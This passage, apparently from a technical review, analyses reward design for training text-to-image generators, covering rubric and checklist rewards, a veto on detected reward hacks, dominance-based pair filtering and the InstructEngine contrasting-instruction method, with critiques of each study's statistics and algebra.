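The rubrics do help with diagnosis. One prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. The same picture's rubric scores were high for visual quality but low for prompt details and structure, so a developer could tell what kind of fault to look for.

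In a human study, 30 graduate students chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. One picture came from the original generator, and the other three came from versions trained with a scalar reward, with AutoRule, and with AutoRubric-T2I. The students chose the AutoRubric-T2I picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Kao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 40.7% to 48.9%, which treats all 600 choices as independent even though all 30 students judged the same 20 prompts. If the students had agreed completely on each prompt, the study would contain only 20 independent results, and the margin of error would be about 22 points either way. The true margin lies between the reported one and this extreme. They also don't report how the other 55.2% of the choices were divided, so the lead over AutoRule is unknown.

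### Combining a learned score with checklists

Checklists and rubrics leave out much of what makes a picture attractive, while a learned preference score can overlook missing objects. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* therefore combines them in one reward with three main parts:

- The preference reward is a single learned score, from either the Arena model or PickScore.
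- The faithfulness reward is the share of "yes" answers on a checklist of what the prompt asks for. The 10,000 training prompts have 182,230 such questions, about 18 each.
- The constraint reward is the share of "yes" answers on a second checklist of what should be absent, such as unrequested scenery.

These numbers come on different scales. If preference scores typically vary by 2 and checklist scores by 0.1, a plain sum would mostly follow preference. The developers therefore convert each part $a$ to standard units,

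$$z^{(a)} = \frac{r^{(a)} - \mu^{(a)}}{\sigma^{(a)} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu^{(a)}$ and $\sigma^{(a)}$ are that part's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of pictures, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1.5 means that the picture is 1.5 standard deviations above the batch average.

The constraint reward would do harm if it applied to every prompt, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to see flowers beside it. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open to additions, and the constraint reward counts only for strict prompts. For example, "Cat in red moccasins" is open, while a spaceship seen from above "with no background" is strict. The constraint reward counted for 3,140 of the 10,000 prompts.

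Two of the developers checked these labels by hand on 400 prompts. They agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. They disagreed with 20 of its 120 "strict" labels, so about one in six of those labels would have discouraged additions that the user might have welcomed.

The gate also appears to discard some explicit requests. Neutral prompts have constraint questions too, covering only what the user explicitly excluded, but the published formula gives the constraint reward no weight on these prompts. An exclusion in a neutral prompt then affects training only if the faithfulness checklist or the preference score reflects it.

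### A veto that can only take away

After a first round of training, the developers added detectors for particular hacks. Let $v = 1$ if any detector relevant to the prompt finds a hack, and $v = 0$ otherwise. The preference part becomes

$$\bar z^{(\text{pref})} = z^{(\text{pref})} - v\,\max\big(z^{(\text{pref})}, 0\big)$$

If a detector finds a hack, a preference reward of +1.5 becomes 0, while one of −0.4 stays at −0.4. Without a hack, both stay as they are. The full reward is an unweighted sum,

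$$R = \bar z^{(\text{pref})} + z^{(\text{faith})} + g\,z^{(\text{constr})}$$

with $g = 1$ for strict prompts and $g = 0$ for the rest.

For example, suppose a strict prompt asks for four red apples on a wooden table, painted like a children's book illustration, and the generator makes these three pictures:

| Picture | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraints | Total without veto | Total with veto |
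|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, as requested | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cinematic photograph (hack detected) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Blurred photograph (hack detected) | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the veto, training would favour the cinematic photograph over the requested painting. The veto lowers the photograph's reward to well below the painting's. The painting gets no extra reward for passing the detector, so the generator can't keep raising its reward by making images less and less photographic.

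The developers also tried adding the detectors' output to the reward as another term, instead of using it as a veto to block undeserved rewards. The generator's win rate against the original was then 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore in place of the Arena model, the rates were 41.9% and 57.1%.

The veto can fail because the zero point of preference scores is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The developers say they take the average over the whole batch, which contains 48 prompts with 24 pictures each. If one prompt's pictures score from −1.4 to −0.4, a hacked picture at −0.4 has the best preference score in its group, and the veto leaves it unchanged. If another prompt's pictures score from 1.0 to 2.0, the veto lowers a hacked picture at 2.0 to 0, far below every other picture in its group. Measuring each preference score against its own prompt's average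 would remove this difference.

### From the reward to the generator

The reward then determines how each picture is used in training. The developers use DiffusionNFT, which trains on noised versions of finished pictures and so doesn't need to follow the steps that produced them. Each picture gets a weight $\tilde r$ between 0 and 1. With the setting the developers chose, the loss is

$$\tilde r\,\lVert v - v_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\lVert (2v_{\text{old}} - v) - v_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

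Here $v$ is the current generator's prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the version that made the picture, and $v_{\text{target}}$ is the prediction that would lead back to the picture. At a weight of 1, the generator learns to reproduce the picture. At 0, it learns to move equally far from $v_{\text{old}}$ in the opposite direction. At 0.5, the two terms balance at $v_{\text{old}}$.

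To set each picture's weight, the developers subtract the prompt's average reward from the picture's reward and divide by the batch's standard deviation. They then rescale the result so that an average picture gets 0.5 and each standard deviation above the average adds 0.1. A picture would have to be five standard deviations above its group's average to reach 1.

By this point, the three named parts have become a single number, so the generator receives no information about why a picture did well.

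### What each part added

The developers trained FLUX.2 [dev] with several versions of the reward. A judge model then compared each trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts. Every version in this table that has a preference reward uses the Arena model, except the mixture in the first row.

| Training reward | Wins, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Published mixture of PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP and two task-specific rewards | 29.0% | 39.6% |
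| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and gated constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same with hack detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The checklist alone did worse than the opaque preference score alone according to both judges, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either judge. The generator trained on the checklist alone washed out detail and dropped requested styles and scenery, much like the simple, object-centred scenes produced with Grounding DINO as the reward. An auditor could read all 182,230 questions and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the problem is what the questions leave out.

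The preference score failed in a different way. The generator trained on the Arena score alone won less than half the time in a separate comparison of faithfulness to the prompt, and its win rate kept falling during training. It matched or beat the original in aesthetics, and a single score allows this trade of faithfulness for aesthetics.

Combining the two gave 58.9%, well above either one. But the published mixture gave only 29.0%, so adding more rewards doesn't help by itself. The mixture's main components are all learned scores based on CLIP, so they may well share the same faults.

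The value of the gated constraints is less certain. The developers report that their reward gains 7.1 points over preference and faithfulness with the Arena model and 4.9 with PickScore, but those figures match the averaged generator in the last row. When only the gated constraints are added, the gains with the Arena model and PickScore are 5.3 and 0.4 points as scored by Gemini, and 0.4 and 7.4 as scored by GPT-5.4. Both judges' scores show some improvement, but they differ on which version of the reward benefits more.

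The evidence for the gate is stronger than the evidence for the constraint reward itself. Without the gate, the constraints applied to every prompt, and the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena model and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore. The developers show one picture in which the ungated version reduced the background to flat white.

### Finding the hacks

The developers could not tell from the reward which hacks to look for. They examined 205 failures of the best generator from the first round and found two recurring problems. It added garbled or unrequested text, for example on a napkin, and it turned pictures in other styles into cinematic photographs. When one prompt asked for the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept to it, but the trained one drifted towards realism.

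The text detector uses a single picture and applies to every prompt. The style detector applies only when the prompt names a non-photographic style. The judge is shown the new picture and one from the original generator, in both orders, and chooses which looks more like a photograph. The style detector uses two pictures because a judge can't easily tell from one alone whether it is too realistic.

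These detectors did not raise the generator's overall win rate, which went from 64.2% to 63.5%, but they changed which comparisons it won. The judge credited faithfulness for 16% of the generator's wins, up from 9%, and clean text for 9%, up from 3%. The generator clearly lost on 204 prompts without the detectors and 234 with them, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

A win rate tests a hack detector only indirectly. A direct test would count, before and after, how many pictures contain garbled text or ignore the requested style. Preferably people would do the counting, since the judge that runs the detectors could miss the same flaws the detectors miss. The developers don't report such a count. Their method also covers only hacks that someone has already noticed.

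The last step, motivated by the overlap in losses, was to average the two generators' weights. The averaged generator won 66.0% of its comparisons. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave 64.4%, so combining different rewards probably helped, though the difference is within the margin of error. Averaging makes the final generator less transparent, because it was not trained on any single reward that a developer could write down.

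### A second generator and live votes

The developers repeated the first round on Ideogram 4, a generator known for rendering text well. Preference training damaged that ability, so they added a reward for text. A vision-language model transcribes the picture without seeing the prompt, and a formula compares its transcription with the requested words:

$$0.5 \times \text{exact match} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{share of words found}$$

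If the prompt specifies "OPEN DAILY" and the sign reads "OPEN DALY", the text is not an exact match and only one of the two words is correct. With a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.37, of which 0.27 comes from similarity and 0.10 from the correct word. Hiding the prompt from the judge is a sensible precaution, because a judge that is shown the requested words may output them even when the sign is misspelled.

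With Gemini as the judge, the generator trained on only the preference and text rewards won 26.6% of comparisons with the original Ideogram 4. Adding faithfulness raised this to 40.1%, and adding gated constraints raised it to 55.3%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the last two versions won 57.9% and 62.3%, so whether faithfulness was enough to beat the original depends on the judge. The developers saw no clear hacks in the result and did not build detectors for it.

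They then entered the trained generators in Arena's public leaderboard.

| Generator | Arena score |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], original | 1132.8 ± 14 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], first round | 1190.3 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], averaged weights | 1202.1 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4, original | 1204 ± 4 |
| Ideogram 4, first round | 1223.5 ± 13 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 69-point gain for FLUX.2 [dev] means the trained version would beat the original about 60% of the time, which is between the 66.0% from Gemini and the 57.2% from GPT-5.4. The gain for Ideogram 4 corresponds to about 53%. It put the trained version ahead of every open model on the leaderboard as of September 4, 2026, but behind the best commercial ones. The difference of about 12 points between the first round and the averaged weights is too small to distinguish from chance.

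These votes are the strongest evidence in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, because they don't depend on a judge model. But they aren't independent of the training. The developers, most of whom work for the company that runs the leaderboard, trained the preference reward on its votes and took the training prompts from its users. The result shows that the method pleases Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from other people's.

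The win rates also come from only one random seed, and the developers reported the best of five checkpoints from each run after testing all five on the 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best checkpoint this way could raise a win rate by up to about 1.5 points by chance. The developers partly address this by testing on 791 prompts from another benchmark, MMRB2, which they did not use to choose the checkpoints. There the averaged generator won 60.1%, preference alone 52.7% and the checklist alone 33.6%. Adding the gated constraints to preference and faithfulness raised the win rate by only 0.7 points.

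Outsiders can't retrain the Arena reward without its votes, but they could check most of the method using PickScore, which is public, and the 1,000 training prompts that the developers plan to release. With PickScore, the developers reached 61.5% on these prompts, close to the 62.6% they reached on all 10,000.

### Training only on clear improvements

The veto stops a high preference score from offsetting a detected hack, but beauty can still offset the absence of something the prompt asked for, such as an apple. With VisionReward, Xu and colleagues take a stricter approach and remove training pairs in which the preferred image is better in some respects but worse in others.

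They first showed that the problem also affects training without a separate reward model. They trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic and used VisionReward's questions to compare the pictures across 18 topics. Both the human preference pairs and the trained generator's pictures were biased on several topics, so a generator can learn a one-sided preference directly from human votes.

Their rule keeps a pair only if the winner is at least as good as the loser on every dimension $k$:

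$$R_k(x^w) \ge R_k(x^l) \quad \text{for all } k$$

Here $R_k$ is the weighted sum of VisionReward's answers to the questions in that dimension. A beautiful picture of four apples and a plain picture of three would form a valid pair, but a plain picture of four and a beautiful picture of three would not, because each is better in one respect. Diffusion-DPO then trains on the remaining pairs as usual.

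The experiment that isolates the rule's effect used CogVideoX-5B, a video generator, with about 5,000 pairs for each method. The prompt-match score fell from 1.733 to 1.697 when pairs were chosen by total score, but rose to 1.766 with the rule. The movement score fell from 0.053 under both methods, to 0.034 with total score and 0.042 with the rule. The total score rose from 4.303 to 4.515 with total score and 4.573 with the rule. Both the choice of pairs and the measured results depended on VisionReward, so a fault in its answers would affect both. The experiment shows that the rule balances VisionReward's own scores better, but it doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

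The rule can protect only the qualities that VisionReward measures. For example, a winning image with worse hands could still pass, because the question about whether hands are essentially correct has no weight. The rule also discards every pair that shows how people weigh one quality against another, and some users would want a generator to learn those trade-offs.

Ba and colleagues use the same idea of dominance to set training targets. They generate 50 pictures for each prompt and keep each one unless another is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards those of the pictures they kept, so each prompt has a target that the generator has already shown it can reach. At intervals, GPT-4o inspects new pictures for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the procedure drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier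 checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

They also count how often a trained generator beats the original on all four of their rewards. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPS alone raised the HPS score for 88.3% of pictures, but only 8.0% improved on all four rewards. Their own method raised that share to 17.1%. Yet in a test on a different set of prompts, ten annotators preferred that method's pictures over those from the original generator 76.3% of the time. People evidently accept many pictures that improve on some rewards but not all.

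## Building training pairs from contrasting instructions

The rewards in the last section all judge finished pictures. In InstructEngine, an April 2025 preprint, Lu and colleagues instead write two instructions that differ in a known way. They have a generator draw a picture for each, then train on matching each picture to its own instruction. People don't have to compare the pictures, and they can read how the instructions differ.

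### The case against reward models

Lu and colleagues object to reward models because people have to label the training data, which makes it expensive to collect more. They add that training and running a reward model takes extra computation without guaranteeing correct judgments, and that its scores can be biased and come without reasons. They also object that existing methods, including Diffusion-DPO, learn only from comparisons between images and ignore what the text could contribute. Other researchers had already obtained better images by refining users' prompts, without changing the generator.

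The cost objection to human labeling is fairly weak at InstructEngine's scale. At HPDv2's rate of less than one yuan per comparison, wages for the finished dataset's 49,432 comparisons would be under 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. Automation matters more to a developer who needs millions of pairs or has to replace them often. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, note that existing preference data may stop working when developers switch to a newer generator.

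### From themes to pictures

The pipeline has four stages:

1. People sorted 1,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic into six themes: people, animals, landscapes, scenes, architecture, and art and abstraction. GPT-4o expanded these to 40 themes and divided each into 20 subtopics, which makes 800. It divided animals by habitat and by activity, for example.
2. GPT-4o listed specific entities for each subtopic. The developers used CLIP to remove entities whose names were too unlike the subtopic, and GPT-4o checked the rest. This left 15,000 entities, such as football fields and climbing gyms under "sports architecture".
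3. Contrasting details turned the entities into 26,430 pairs of instructions.
4. SDXL drew eight pictures for each instruction, and BLIP chose the one that matched it best. GPT-4o then filtered out mismatches, which left 24,716 instances of two instructions and two pictures.

The introduction to *InstructEngine* gives 20 themes, but the method section gives 40. Only 40 is consistent with the total of 800 subtopics, so 20 is probably a mistake.

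The two instructions in a pair differ in content, realism or aesthetics. In a content pair, the difference is in objects, numbers or physical attributes. For example, one instruction describes a single model wearing a necklace and earrings, and the other describes several models without accessories. A realism pair contrasts an ordinary scene with an impossible or distorted one, such as an indoor pool with regular chairs and a pool smaller than a bathtub with gigantic chairs. An aesthetic pair contrasts two looks, such as a sea of vibrant flowers and "gray blooms that appear lifeless". Lu and colleagues don't say how many pairs there are of each kind.

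Besides sorting the first 1,000 prompts, people reviewed the themes and subtopics and merged those that overlapped. The developers also chose the three kinds of contrast and wrote rules for the models to follow. Models did the rest, and Lu and colleagues describe no human check of the finished instructions or pictures.

Such a check would have been useful because SDXL often fails to draw what a prompt asks for. On GenEval, it gets the relative position of two objects right only 15% of the time. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, all eight would fail for 27% of instructions. Yet the final filter removed only 6.5% of the pairs, even though both pictures in a pair had to match. Perhaps few of InstructEngine's instructions are that difficult, or GPT-4o let some mismatched pictures through.

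The pipeline also has its own computing bill. SDXL had to draw 422,880 pictures, and the dataset keeps about one in nine of them.

### Each picture wins once

Let $c_1$ be the instruction that asks for vibrant flowers, $c_2$ the one that asks for gray flowers, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the pictures generated from them. As in Diffusion-DPO, $\Delta(c,x)$ is the new generator's denoising error on picture $x$ under instruction $c$ minus the reference model's, so it is negative when the new generator has the lower error.

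Under $c_1$, the vibrant picture wins and the gray one loses, so training should lower $\Delta(c_1,x_1) - \Delta(c_1,x_2)$. Under $c_2$ the gray picture wins, so training should also lower $\Delta(c_2,x_2) - \Delta(c_2,x_1)$. Lu and colleagues add the two differences and put the sum into a single loss, which they call cross-validation alignment:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega(\lambda_t)\big[\Delta(c_1,x_1) - \Delta(c_1,x_2) + \Delta(c_2,x_2) - \Delta(c_2,x_1)\big]\Big)$$

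The four terms form a square:

| Instruction | Error on the vibrant picture | Error on the gray picture |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrant flowers | Should fall | Should rise |
| Gray flowers | Should rise | Should fall |

Suppose the two errors in the "should fall" cells have fallen by 0.02 and 0.01, and the two in the "should rise" cells have each risen by 0.01. The sum in square brackets is then −0.05. If the factors in front again multiply to 20, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(1) \approx 0.31$, down from 0.69 at the start.

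Because the loss depends only on the sum, success under one instruction can keep the loss low even when training fails under the other. For example, the vibrant instruction might contribute +3 to the number inside $\sigma$ and the gray instruction −1, meaning that training has made the generator favour the wrong picture for the gray instruction. The combined loss is still low, at $-\ln\sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. With a separate loss for each instruction, the gray one would contribute 1.31.

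Equation 8 in *InstructEngine* differs from the version above. It subtracts the losing term for the first instruction twice and never uses the one for the second, although Lu and colleagues define both just before it. This is almost certainly an indexing error, because the DPO derivation requires the incomputable rescaling factor for each prompt to cancel, and with the printed indices it doesn't.

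### Two texts and one picture

Each row of the square compares two pictures under one instruction, and each column compares two instructions for one picture. One could also train on the column comparisons. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on comparisons between answers and between instructions, and reports an average improvement of 2.51% over ordinary DPO.

Lu and colleagues tried the text comparisons and dropped them. They gave two reasons. First, a generator has to learn to go from text to picture, whereas telling two texts apart from one picture reverses the direction. Second, paired instructions share many words, so the network represents them almost identically, while two pictures usually differ a great deal. In their experiment, training with the text comparisons lowered SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.610 to 0.160, while training without them raised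 it to 0.872.

The result is real enough, but the algebra casts doubt on the explanation. Added up by columns, the square gives

$$\big[\Delta(c_1,x_1) - \Delta(c_2,x_1)\big] + \big[\Delta(c_2,x_2) - \Delta(c_1,x_2)\big]$$

These are the same four terms, with the same signs, as in the loss that Lu and colleagues kept. If every term for a picture uses the same noise and timestep, the text comparisons and the image comparisons have the same total. Adding the text comparisons therefore changes nothing in the IOPO loss, where a single $\sigma$ applies to the whole sum and a factor of one half prevents double counting. The collapse must depend on how Lu and colleagues added them. They give no formula for this version, but they plot a separate loss curve for the text comparisons, which suggests that each kind of comparison had its own loss.

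That curve fell quickly to almost zero, and they conclude that the text comparisons contain no useful information. But if the generator couldn't tell the two instructions apart, the loss would have stayed near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A loss near zero means it did, perhaps by a very small margin. Cheng Xian and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5,000 in similar training, where an error gap of 0.001 brings the loss below 0.01 (ignoring the timestep weight). A generator can create this gap just by getting worse at denoising the picture under the wrong instruction, and this damage may spread to its ordinary output.

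Cheng Xian and colleagues found a way around the same problem. Their method trains only on text comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash alters the captions of existing, well-captioned pictures, for example by changing three trees to five, and the generator learns to prefer the original caption for each picture. At first, image quality declined after several hundred steps. They fixed this by capping the error under the wrong caption slightly above the reference model's error, so that increasing it further has no benefit.

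With the cap, text comparisons worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cheng Xian and colleagues compared their DPO version of the method with Diffusion-DPO trained on pairs in which the losing picture came from the altered caption. Their version had the higher win rate against the original generator in all 16 combinations of four prompt sets and four automatic metrics. On HPDv2's prompts with ImageReward as the judge, for example, it won 82.25% of the time and Diffusion-DPO won 70.00%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the captioned pictures, the first stage of both methods, had already reached 76.00%.

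This result shows that a generator can learn from two texts and one picture, so the direction of the comparison doesn't prevent learning. It doesn't show that text comparisons are better than Lu and colleagues' image comparisons. In the Diffusion-DPO baseline, the winning pictures came from a stronger generator than the losing ones, so the baseline could learn from picture quality instead of the caption. InstructEngine avoids this because each picture wins once and loses once.

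### What the headline gains measure

Lu and colleagues tested their generators on DrawBench, a set of prompts for text-to-image models. They report that the unweighted average of six automatic scores improved by 10.53% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.30% for SDXL. The table shows each score before and after training and its contribution to the improvement.

| Score | SD 1.5 | Share of the gain | SDXL | Share of the gain |
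|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.017 → 0.524 | 79.4% | 0.610 → 0.872 | 66.7% |
| Aesthetic score | 5.237 → 5.336 | 14.5% | 5.502 → 5.590 | 22.6% |
| CLIP | 0.271 → 0.287 | 2.4% | 0.278 → 0.292 | 3.5% |
| BLIP | 0.488 → 0.503 | 2.3% | 0.507 → 0.526 | 4.9% |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 → 0.282 | 0.8% | 0.286 → 0.292 | 1.5% |
| PickScore | 0.214 → 0.217 | 0.5% | 0.226 → 0.229 | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.078 → 1.192 | | 1.235 → 1.300 | |

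ImageReward thus accounts for about four-fifths of the first gain and two-thirds of the second. It is a scalar reward, the kind that Lu and colleagues set out to replace. Evaluating a generator with it is less risky than training against it, but a percentage that depends so heavily on ImageReward can't be more interpretable than ImageReward is.

The percentages also depend on arbitrary choices of scale. The aesthetic score makes up 81% of the original total for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the 10.53% gain is mostly a rise in ImageReward divided by an aesthetic score. ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 5 to all its scores would reduce the gain to 5.9%. PickScore often appears on a scale a hundred times larger. The portraits that Mannering and colleagues tested, for example, scored about 20. With PickScore on that scale, the two gains would be 3.7% and 2.3%.

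InstructEngine does better in a comparison that ignores scale. For both generators, it came first on ImageReward, CLIP, BLIP and the aesthetic score, ahead of ReFL, Diffusion-DPO and two versions trained on pairs selected using HPSv2. It came second to Diffusion-DPO on PickScore and third on HPSv2, behind those two versions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to shared data, since Diffusion-DPO and PickScore were both trained on Pick-a-Pic data. They take it as evidence that learned preference scores are biased towards their own sources, which seems fair.

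The CLIP results are informative because CLIP was not trained on preferences. Diffusion-DPO and both HPSv2 versions lowered SDXL's CLIP score, while InstructEngine raised it by more than ReFL did, as one would expect from a loss based on which picture goes with which text. BLIP scores are less independent evidence because BLIP was used to select the training pictures and ImageReward was built from it.

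InstructEngine also used less data than Diffusion-DPO, which used 851,293 human preference pairs to InstructEngine's 24,716 instances. At a batch size of 128, one pass through InstructEngine's data takes about 193 updates.

### Separating the causes

Lu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using SDXL, with the following results:

| Version | ImageReward | HPSv2 | BLIP | Aesthetic score |
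|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 0.610 | 0.286 | 0.507 | 5.502 |
| Full InstructEngine | 0.872 | 0.292 | 0.526 | 5.590 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures | 0.690 | 0.292 | 0.521 | 5.485 |
| Diffusion-DPO, instructions not paired | 0.728 | 0.292 | 0.516 | 5.455 |
| Text comparisons kept | 0.160 | 0.282 | 0.484 | 5.478 |
| Random choice among the eight pictures | 0.822 | 0.288 | 0.522 | 5.575 |
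| Pictures from FLUX1.1 [pro] | 0.861 | 0.291 | 0.507 | 5.719 |

On ImageReward, ordinary fine-tuning gives 30% of the full gain and Diffusion-DPO gives 45%, so the contrast between instructions seems to contribute a good deal. But on BLIP, ordinary fine-tuning gives 73% of the gain, and on HPSv2 it matches the full method. Lu and colleagues don't explain where the losing pictures came from when the instructions were not paired, so the effect of removing the pairing is hard to judge. They also report one figure for each version, without repeated runs.

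Choosing pictures at random instead of with BLIP keeps about four-fifths of the gain on both ImageReward and BLIP. Using BLIP both to select pictures and to score the results therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. The version with pictures from FLUX1.1 [pro], a commercial generator, had the best aesthetic score, but its BLIP score hardly improved. It used only one picture per instruction to save money, so there was no selection. Random choice among SDXL's pictures also lacked selection by BLIP but still gave a better BLIP score, so something about the FLUX pictures themselves must also have mattered.

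There is no such breakdown for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the gain is larger and its cause less certain. Its ImageReward score rose from −0.017 to 0.524, most of the way to the original SDXL's 0.610. SDXL, a stronger generator, generated all the training images, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have improved by acquiring SDXL's existing abilities (distillation). Ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same images would show how much of the gain depends on contrasting instructions.

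One baseline kept InstructEngine's instructions but used HPSv2 to pick the best and worst of eight SDXL pictures for each instruction. Training on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO raised the average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 9.06%, compared with 10.53% for InstructEngine. For SDXL, the gains were 3.47% and 5.30%. A developer who accepts an opaque scorer can therefore get most of the measured improvement from the same instructions.

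The prompts do seem to be good. In another test on SDXL, Lu and colleagues kept the HPSv2 procedure and varied only the source of the prompts. InstructEngine's prompts did better than those from Pick-a-Pic or DiffusionDB at every dataset size. With only 2,000 prompts, InstructEngine's improved the generator slightly, while the others made it worse. This supports the work on themes and subtopics but doesn't test the contrasts, because the HPSv2 procedure doesn't pair instructions.

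### Ten annotators

Because automatic scores can mislead, Lu and colleagues also had ten people compare images from InstructEngine-trained SDXL with images from four alternatives: the original SDXL, ReFL, Diffusion-DPO and the better HPSv2 version. Each method generated 200 images, and the annotators didn't know which method had produced which image. They preferred InstructEngine's images in more than half of the comparisons with each alternative.

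Annotators could also declare a tie, so this result is stronger than it sounds. A method that wins 52% of comparisons and ties 15% loses only 33%. That lead would be convincing even though, with 200 prompts, chance alone could move the win rate by about 7 points in either direction. The variation would be about that large even if all ten annotators judged every picture, because their judgments of the same picture aren't independent.

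It is hard to tell from the study why people preferred these pictures, because annotators gave one verdict on several qualities together. *InstructEngine* lists these as aesthetics, safety, rationality and consistency in one place and as consistency, aesthetics and realism in another. A win could mean the picture followed the prompt better or looked nicer. Lu and colleagues also don't report how often the annotators agreed. The study covered only SDXL, so there is no human evidence for the larger gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

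### What a reader can see

Lu and colleagues call their preferences interpretable because they consist of differences between instructions. This is true of the training data, and it allows checks that the votes in Pick-a-Pic do not. An auditor who has the instructions can search them for pairs about numbers of objects, see what GPT-4o treated as the opposite of "vibrant", and remove contrasts that seem misguided.

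This method provides the first degree of transparency, stated criteria, but only for the text. The two pictures can also differ in ways that neither instruction mentions, such as the camera angle or the background, and training uses the whole picture. BLIP selects one of eight pictures without an explanation. The trained generator is no easier to inspect than one trained on human votes. Its implicit reward is a single number that isn't linked to any instruction, so if the generator starts to draw odd chairs, nobody can trace the fault to a particular training pair, such as the one about the swimming pool.

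The instructions are also easy to misread. Someone who sees "vibrant" next to "gray" and "lifeless" will probably assume that training favours vibrant flowers. It doesn't, because the gray picture wins under its own instruction. To see this in the loss, suppose that the implicit reward is the sum of how well a picture matches its instruction, $m(c,x)$, and how good it looks, $a(x)$. The loss depends on the reward of the two matched combinations minus that of the two mismatched ones:

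$$\big[m(c_1,x_1)+a(x_1)\big] + \big[m(c_2,x_2)+a(x_2)\big] - \big[m(c_1,x_2)+a(x_2)\big] - \big[m(c_2,x_1)+a(x_1)\big]$$

Each $a$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the attractiveness of the pictures cancels out. If both pictures score 0.8 for matching their own instruction and 0.1 for matching the other, the result is 1.4 whether or not the vibrant picture is prettier than the gray one. Realism has no effect either, since the picture of a tiny pool is preferred whenever the instruction asks for a tiny pool. These pairs teach the generator what words like "gray" and "gigantic" mean in a picture, without ranking the vibrant flowers above the gray ones.

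The aesthetic score nevertheless rose for both generators, and people liked the pictures, so training had more effect than expected from the cancellation. One possible reason is that the loss strengthens the prompt's effect on the picture, much as classifier-free guidance does. Another is that people value a picture that shows what they asked for. In examples from Cheng Xian and colleagues, annotators choosing between two attractive pictures preferred the one that followed the prompt, such as a scene with two portals over a scene with one.

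A prompt that doesn't specify a look, such as "a sea of flowers", would test whether training had changed the generator's default style as well as its response to style instructions. If its flowers were more colourful than the original generator's, the default would have changed. Lu and colleagues' examples are more vivid and detailed than SDXL's, but they don't separate the two effects.

There is also a good argument for teaching obedience to the prompt rather than general taste. A user who asks for grey, lifeless flowers may be illustrating grief or a drought, and a generator that returns bright ones has failed. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that training on general taste causes such failures. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They then tested whether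 reward models, given the rewritten caption, scored a picture made from it higher than a conventional one. A large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed well with people's, supplied the correct answers.

HPSv3 chose correctly only 38.1% of the time, worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 reached 56.5%, ImageReward 76.2% and PickScore 85.1%. CLIP and BLIP, which have no preference training, reached 91.3% and 96.5%. BLIP was therefore a sensible model for selecting InstructEngine's pictures. A preference model such as HPSv3 might have picked the least gray of the eight gray pictures.

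Guo and colleagues found a similar difference between generators. When they switched Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from an ordinary caption to the rewritten one, its HPSv3 score for the ordinary caption fell by 5.2 points, as it should if the generator draws the unattractive picture the user asked for. After training on GenEval's object checks, which reward following the prompt, the fall was still 4.9 points. After training on PickScore, which rewards general taste, it was only 2.8 points, a reduction of almost half. Nobody has run this test on InstructEngine, but its loss does not train the generator to brighten the flowers.

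## Other ways to replace human comparisons

InstructEngine derives preferences from differences between two instructions. Other methods derive them from a vision-language model that rates pictures, existing reward models, altered captions, or datasets that test image understanding. None of these methods involves paying people to compare new pictures, though most still use human votes indirectly.

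### A vision-language model as annotator

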